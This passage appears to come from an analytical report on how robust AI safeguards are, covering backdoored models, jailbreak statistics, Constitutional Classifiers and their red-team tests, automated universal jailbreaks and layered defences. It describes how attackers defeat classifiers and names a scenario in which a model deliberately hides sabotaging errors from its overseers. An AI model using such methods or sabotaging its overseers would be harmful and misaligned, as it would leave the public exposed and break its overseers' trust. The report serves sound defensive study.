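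Sheshadri and colleagues got stronger results with an attacker that changes the activations to make a particular kind of harmful answer more likely, instead of just making the correct answer less likely. They used five models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords that switched off the models' refusals. A separate model scored the answers to prompts containing the keyword, giving safer answers higher scores.

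On four of the five models, the original scores ranged from −12.9 to −4.6. Ordinary preference training with DPO left them between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding latent attacks raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, while adding latent attacks greatly weakened it. Adding latent attacks lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

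The method also helped against jailbreaks. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against both latent attacks and attacks on the word embeddings cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. A handwritten jailbreak that presented the request as a school history question still worked.

Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their results when they suggest that their method solves the sleeper agent problem. Their attacker didn't need the keyword, but it did need a rough idea of the bad behaviour, which it got from a collection of harmful texts. A model that inserted a subtle error into a financial report would be much harder to catch if nobody thought to target that behaviour. The team also worked only with models below 10 billion parameters, and the five backdoors weren't those of *Sleeper Agents*.

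The main weakness is that the changed activations may not match any real input. Casper and colleagues note that real inputs can't produce every internal state. Changing activations directly makes the search easier because the attacker doesn't have to find a prompt that causes the state. But training may then protect the model against states that can never occur, which could make the model less useful or interfere with defences against real attacks.

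The attacker can also miss the activations that cause the failure. Casper and colleagues kept each changed value within the range observed on the current batch of training inputs, to avoid meaningless activations. A rare trigger could produce values outside that range, and the attack would never reach them.

Latent training would guarantee good behavior on the trigger if the model behaved well at every state within the limit and the trigger's state were one of them. A gradient search doesn't establish that the model behaves well at every such state, and nobody can check whether the trigger's state is within the limit without having the trigger. Casper and colleagues add that it is hard to choose the size of the change in a principled way and that the results depend on which layer they attack.

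## How much protection is there when failures are rare or costly to find?

Adversarial training may make failures rare or hard to find even if it can't remove them all. How much this helps depends on how often attackers can try and how much damage one successful attack does.

### What happens when an attacker can retry

GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of queries. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

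$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.05%, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 10,000. A simple program can send that many prompts. Once a prompt works, the attacker can often reuse it, so the low success rate applies only until the first success.

Limits on attempts help by making each attempt more expensive. Suppose a service closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. Each account then has about a 1% chance of success, so an attacker needs about 100 accounts on average. The attacker still makes about 2,000 attempts in total, but has to pay for the accounts and is easier to notice.

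Attempts are also rarely independent. Suppose the defender always fails on one harmful request in 2,000 and never on the others. The average failure rate is still 0.05%, but someone who wants help with one particular request gains nothing by trying 10,000 times. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks developed on a small language model and tried on a larger one. The success rate rose quickly over the first few attempts and then levelled off at 15%.

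Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, who may learn from each refusal. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The attacker's success rate was 2.19% with single messages and 11.16% in conversations against Claude Opus 4.5, and 2.74% and 24.68% against GPT-5.4, though three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations. The formula for independent attempts can therefore overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

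### What a test with no failures can establish

Suppose a tester tries $n$ random inputs and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run of 1,000 trials shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. The approximation is slightly cautious for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, gives an exact limit of 13.9% for no failures in 20 trials, where the rule gives 15%.

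Showing that a failure rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 clean trials (trials without a failure), and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states as a theorem that, below some failure rate, no feasible number of clean trials is informative evidence of safety. A model that fails once in a million trials would pass a test of 10,000 trials 99% of the time, so the tester would learn almost nothing from a pass about whether that failure exists.

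Language models generate answers partly at random, so the same prompt may get a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that safety tests often take a single answer per prompt, and argues that even hundreds are probably too few. By the rule of three, 300 safe answers to one prompt are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1% on that prompt.

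More fundamentally, the rule covers only inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs because they are different. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode that uses an automatic safety check instead of asking the user for permission. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the failure rate on such scenarios would be at most 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, the bound would be closer to 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. His result doesn't contradict the bound, because his attack wasn't drawn at random from the firm's scenarios.

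*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test, however strict, can rule out an attacker who waits until the system has passed before attacking. Continued monitoring can reduce the damage.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of a classifier built to make failures rare when guarding Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained it on synthetic examples. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model write requests and answers of each kind. They then translated and paraphrased these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.

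They also gave a language model descriptions of known attacks and asked it to invent new ones. Unlike DuoGuard's generator, this model didn't train against the classifier. The finished system had one classifier that read the user's prompt and another that read Claude's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through.

The team was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions, so one lucky answer is much less useful. The team offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with one strategy. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. None of the strategies in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail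 that an unguarded model gave.

The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing, used a longer list of harmless content and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that version's results on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computing needed rose by 23.7%. A version that covered the prototype's wider range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

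These are good results for a usable filter, but 4.4% of 10,000 is still 440 successful prompts. The prompts were a fixed list, though some were designed to get around classifiers. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least one spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their four strategies to be a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

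One success in 3,700 hours is consistent with the prototype's record of no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours. If people find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, then by the rule of three, that record implies with 95% confidence that they need at least 1,000 hours per jailbreak on average. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants were different, but it shows how little the prototype's clean record ruled out.

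### The second generation

Later testing exposed attacks that the two separate classifiers handled badly because neither read the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a replacement whose main classifier reads Claude's answer together with the prompt. To save money, the system first screens all traffic with a probe. The probe is a simple formula applied to activations Claude has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then decides by combining the two scores.

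Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
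| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because the evidence for it is a single vulnerability found in 1,736 hours. If the first and final systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time. The team also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the tests.

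Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% of traffic in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. (This 0.05% is unrelated to GPT-Red's success rate.) But compared with the updated version of the old system in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But no paid tester had got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the third system, and Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the paid programme still found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The rate at which paid testers find vulnerabilities is therefore a poor guide to what a determined expert can do.

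### Tests by outside bodies

Government testers have broken several versions of Anthropic's defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the American and British government institutes that test AI systems found universal jailbreaks, some of them tailored to those defences. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, and one discovery led it to redesign the system. The testers had more help than a criminal would, including internal documents and the classifiers' exact scores.

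UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports a more worrying result. A fully automated attack found a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers, using only whether the classifier had blocked each input. It took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Beating the classifier that screened prompts to GPT-5 with the same method cost about $210.

Cunningham and colleagues' testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, 660,000 attempts would produce about three, so the number of queries isn't surprising. The price matters more, at a twentieth of a cent per query. A failure rate of a few in a million gives little protection when attempts are that cheap and nothing limits them.

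The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, but an ordinary account that set off the classifier so often would probably be closed. The method also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

Many jailbreaks disguise a request in a way that also makes the model worse at answering it. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute's method got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past the deployed classifier on three Claude models, but reduced their ability by less than 5%.

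Attacks have become harder to find. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, for some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. But the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

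### Measuring robustness as a cost

A success rate for a fixed number of attempts doesn't measure how much work each attempt takes. Cryptographers instead measure a system's work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this idea to language models in June 2026 by counting the arithmetic operations that the attacker, the defender and the judge used. Reading or writing $L$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ operations, so 100 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model take about 1.4 trillion.

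They then plotted the share of harmful requests that had succeeded against the average computation spent, and recorded where the curve reached 50%. For two sizes of Qwen2.5, the results were:

| Attack | Success in 10 attempts, 0.5 billion parameters | Success in 10 attempts, 7 billion parameters | Trillions of operations to reach 50%, 0.5 billion | Trillions of operations to reach 50%, 7 billion |
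|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| GCG | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 |

Templates and PAIR succeed almost as often against the larger model as against the smaller one. Breaking the larger model takes between two and three times as much compute with these attacks, and 20 times as much with GCG. But an attacker will normally choose the working method that needs the least compute, and that minimum has risen only from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations. Much of the increase reflects the extra compute needed to run a larger model.

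Safety training can make a model harder to break with one attack and easier with another. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with additional safety training cost 43% more to break with the PAIR attack than the ordinary version, but the GCG attack reached 50% success only against the safety-trained version. Within one model, costs also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, so some kinds can cost much less to elicit than the average suggests.

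Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks adapted to a particular defence, which would probably need fewer operations. Counting operations also leaves out human labour, which was by far the largest expense in the British institute's attack. Later attackers can mostly avoid that labour, so their expenses can fall suddenly if someone publishes a working method.

Costs in dollars are easier to compare with what an attack is worth. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

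$$\frac{c}{p}$$

If each attempt costs one cent and 0.05% of attempts succeed, an attacker spends an average of $20 per success. If the service also closes accounts after 20 blocked attempts and a new account costs $5, the accounts add 25 cents to each attempt, and the average cost per success rises to $520. In this example, closing accounts raises the attacker's cost as much as making the classifier fail 26 times less often.

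In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated such prices for four leading models. The team, which works with the AI-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and experts designed another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

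| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound of the same kind as the rule of three, since nobody found a successful attack whose cost they could measure. It applies only to attacks assembled at random from this toolkit. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target, as the British institute's does. A skilled attacker might therefore break the same models for much less.

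The results also show that one company's success may not protect the public much. A person whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so for harms that any capable model could assist with, protection depends on how hard it is to get help from the least protected model.

### When a high cost is enough

For frequent, minor harms, a low failure rate is nearly as good as a perfect defence. If scammers send 10 million messages and a filter misses 0.05% of them, 5,000 get through. At an average loss of $2 each, the total is $10,000. Halving the failure rate halves the loss, and at some point further improvement costs more than it saves. Many scammers will also give up once a successful scam costs them more than it earns.

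This reasoning fails when one success would be a catastrophe. Every attempt by every attacker over the system's lifetime then counts. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over a million independent attempts, the failure rate has to be below one in 100 million. Demonstrating that would take about 300 million trials without a failure, even if attackers drew their inputs at random. An attacker who wants to cause mass deaths may also not care whether the attack recovers its cost.

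Some catastrophes require an attacker to succeed many times. Sharma and colleagues give a simplified model in which a weapon takes $N$ steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each one. The chance of getting all the answers is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Universal jailbreaks deserve the most attention because they remove this protection. An attacker who has one gets nearly every answer, so the steps no longer fail independently.

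The same question arises when the danger comes from the model itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) examines when it is enough for an AI system to answer correctly most of the time. It is mainly concerned with a system that deliberately saves its errors for cases the overseers can't check, so that the errors add up to sabotage. A low error rate is then reassuring only if a separate argument shows that the permitted number of errors can't do unacceptable damage, even if the system chooses the worst possible ones.

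Failures also matter less if a developer can notice them and repair the defence before they do much harm. Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged during its public demonstration, but says that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger them and then update the classifiers. The British institute likewise recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because it doubts that better classifiers alone would stop its attack. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool, in public testing since November 2026, that detects misuse spread over many requests from business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't store.

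In Singh's experiments with simulated banking tasks and robot work, attackers waited until a system had passed its test and then interfered with it. Monitoring that continued after the test and could withdraw approval reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, even though the attackers could see how the monitor worked. Part of the reduction came from stopping the system, so the system also completed fewer tasks.

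Monitoring is less useful when the harm can't be undone. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it notices within a day, but a patch can't take back dangerous instructions that someone has already read.

### Combining imperfect layers

A developer can put several defences in a row, such as a model trained to refuse, a filter on its input and another on its output. An attack has to get past all of them. For two layers $A$ and $B$, the probability of this is

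$$P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails})$$

If layers $A$ and $B$ each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one attack in 10,000. But $B$ may miss much more than 1% of the attacks that beat $A$. If it misses half of them, the pair misses 0.5% of all attacks, 50 times as many. If it misses all of them, the pair misses 1% and $B$ adds no protection. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety checks for AI agents, confirms that complete overlap gives the highest possible joint failure rate. Attackers push the system towards this case because they search for inputs that beat every layer at once.

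Layers still help when they fail on different attacks. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' attacks against different combinations of defences. A model without safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only 16%, because many testers had changed the question to get it past the filters. Training the model to refuse lowered this to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and the output classifier to 0.5%.

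Cunningham and colleagues found that variety among layers of defense can matter more than the strength of each layer. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifiers' scores than those scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe needs almost no extra compute. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so the probe's scores probably differ because it uses Claude's internal activations, while the classifiers use only text.

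How much protection layers give together also depends on what a refusal reveals. Suppose two unrelated layers each let through 1% of attempts. An attacker who learns only that he was blocked needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked him, and he can keep what beat the first layer while working on the second, he needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in total. A developer can make the attack harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked it. But a layer that is easy to beat on its own adds little either way. The British institute found the model's own refusals much easier to get around than the classifiers, so nearly all the effort in its attack went into beating the classifiers.

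Layers can also share a fault unrelated to their training. One of the testers' reports on Sharma and colleagues' prototype at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens afterwards.
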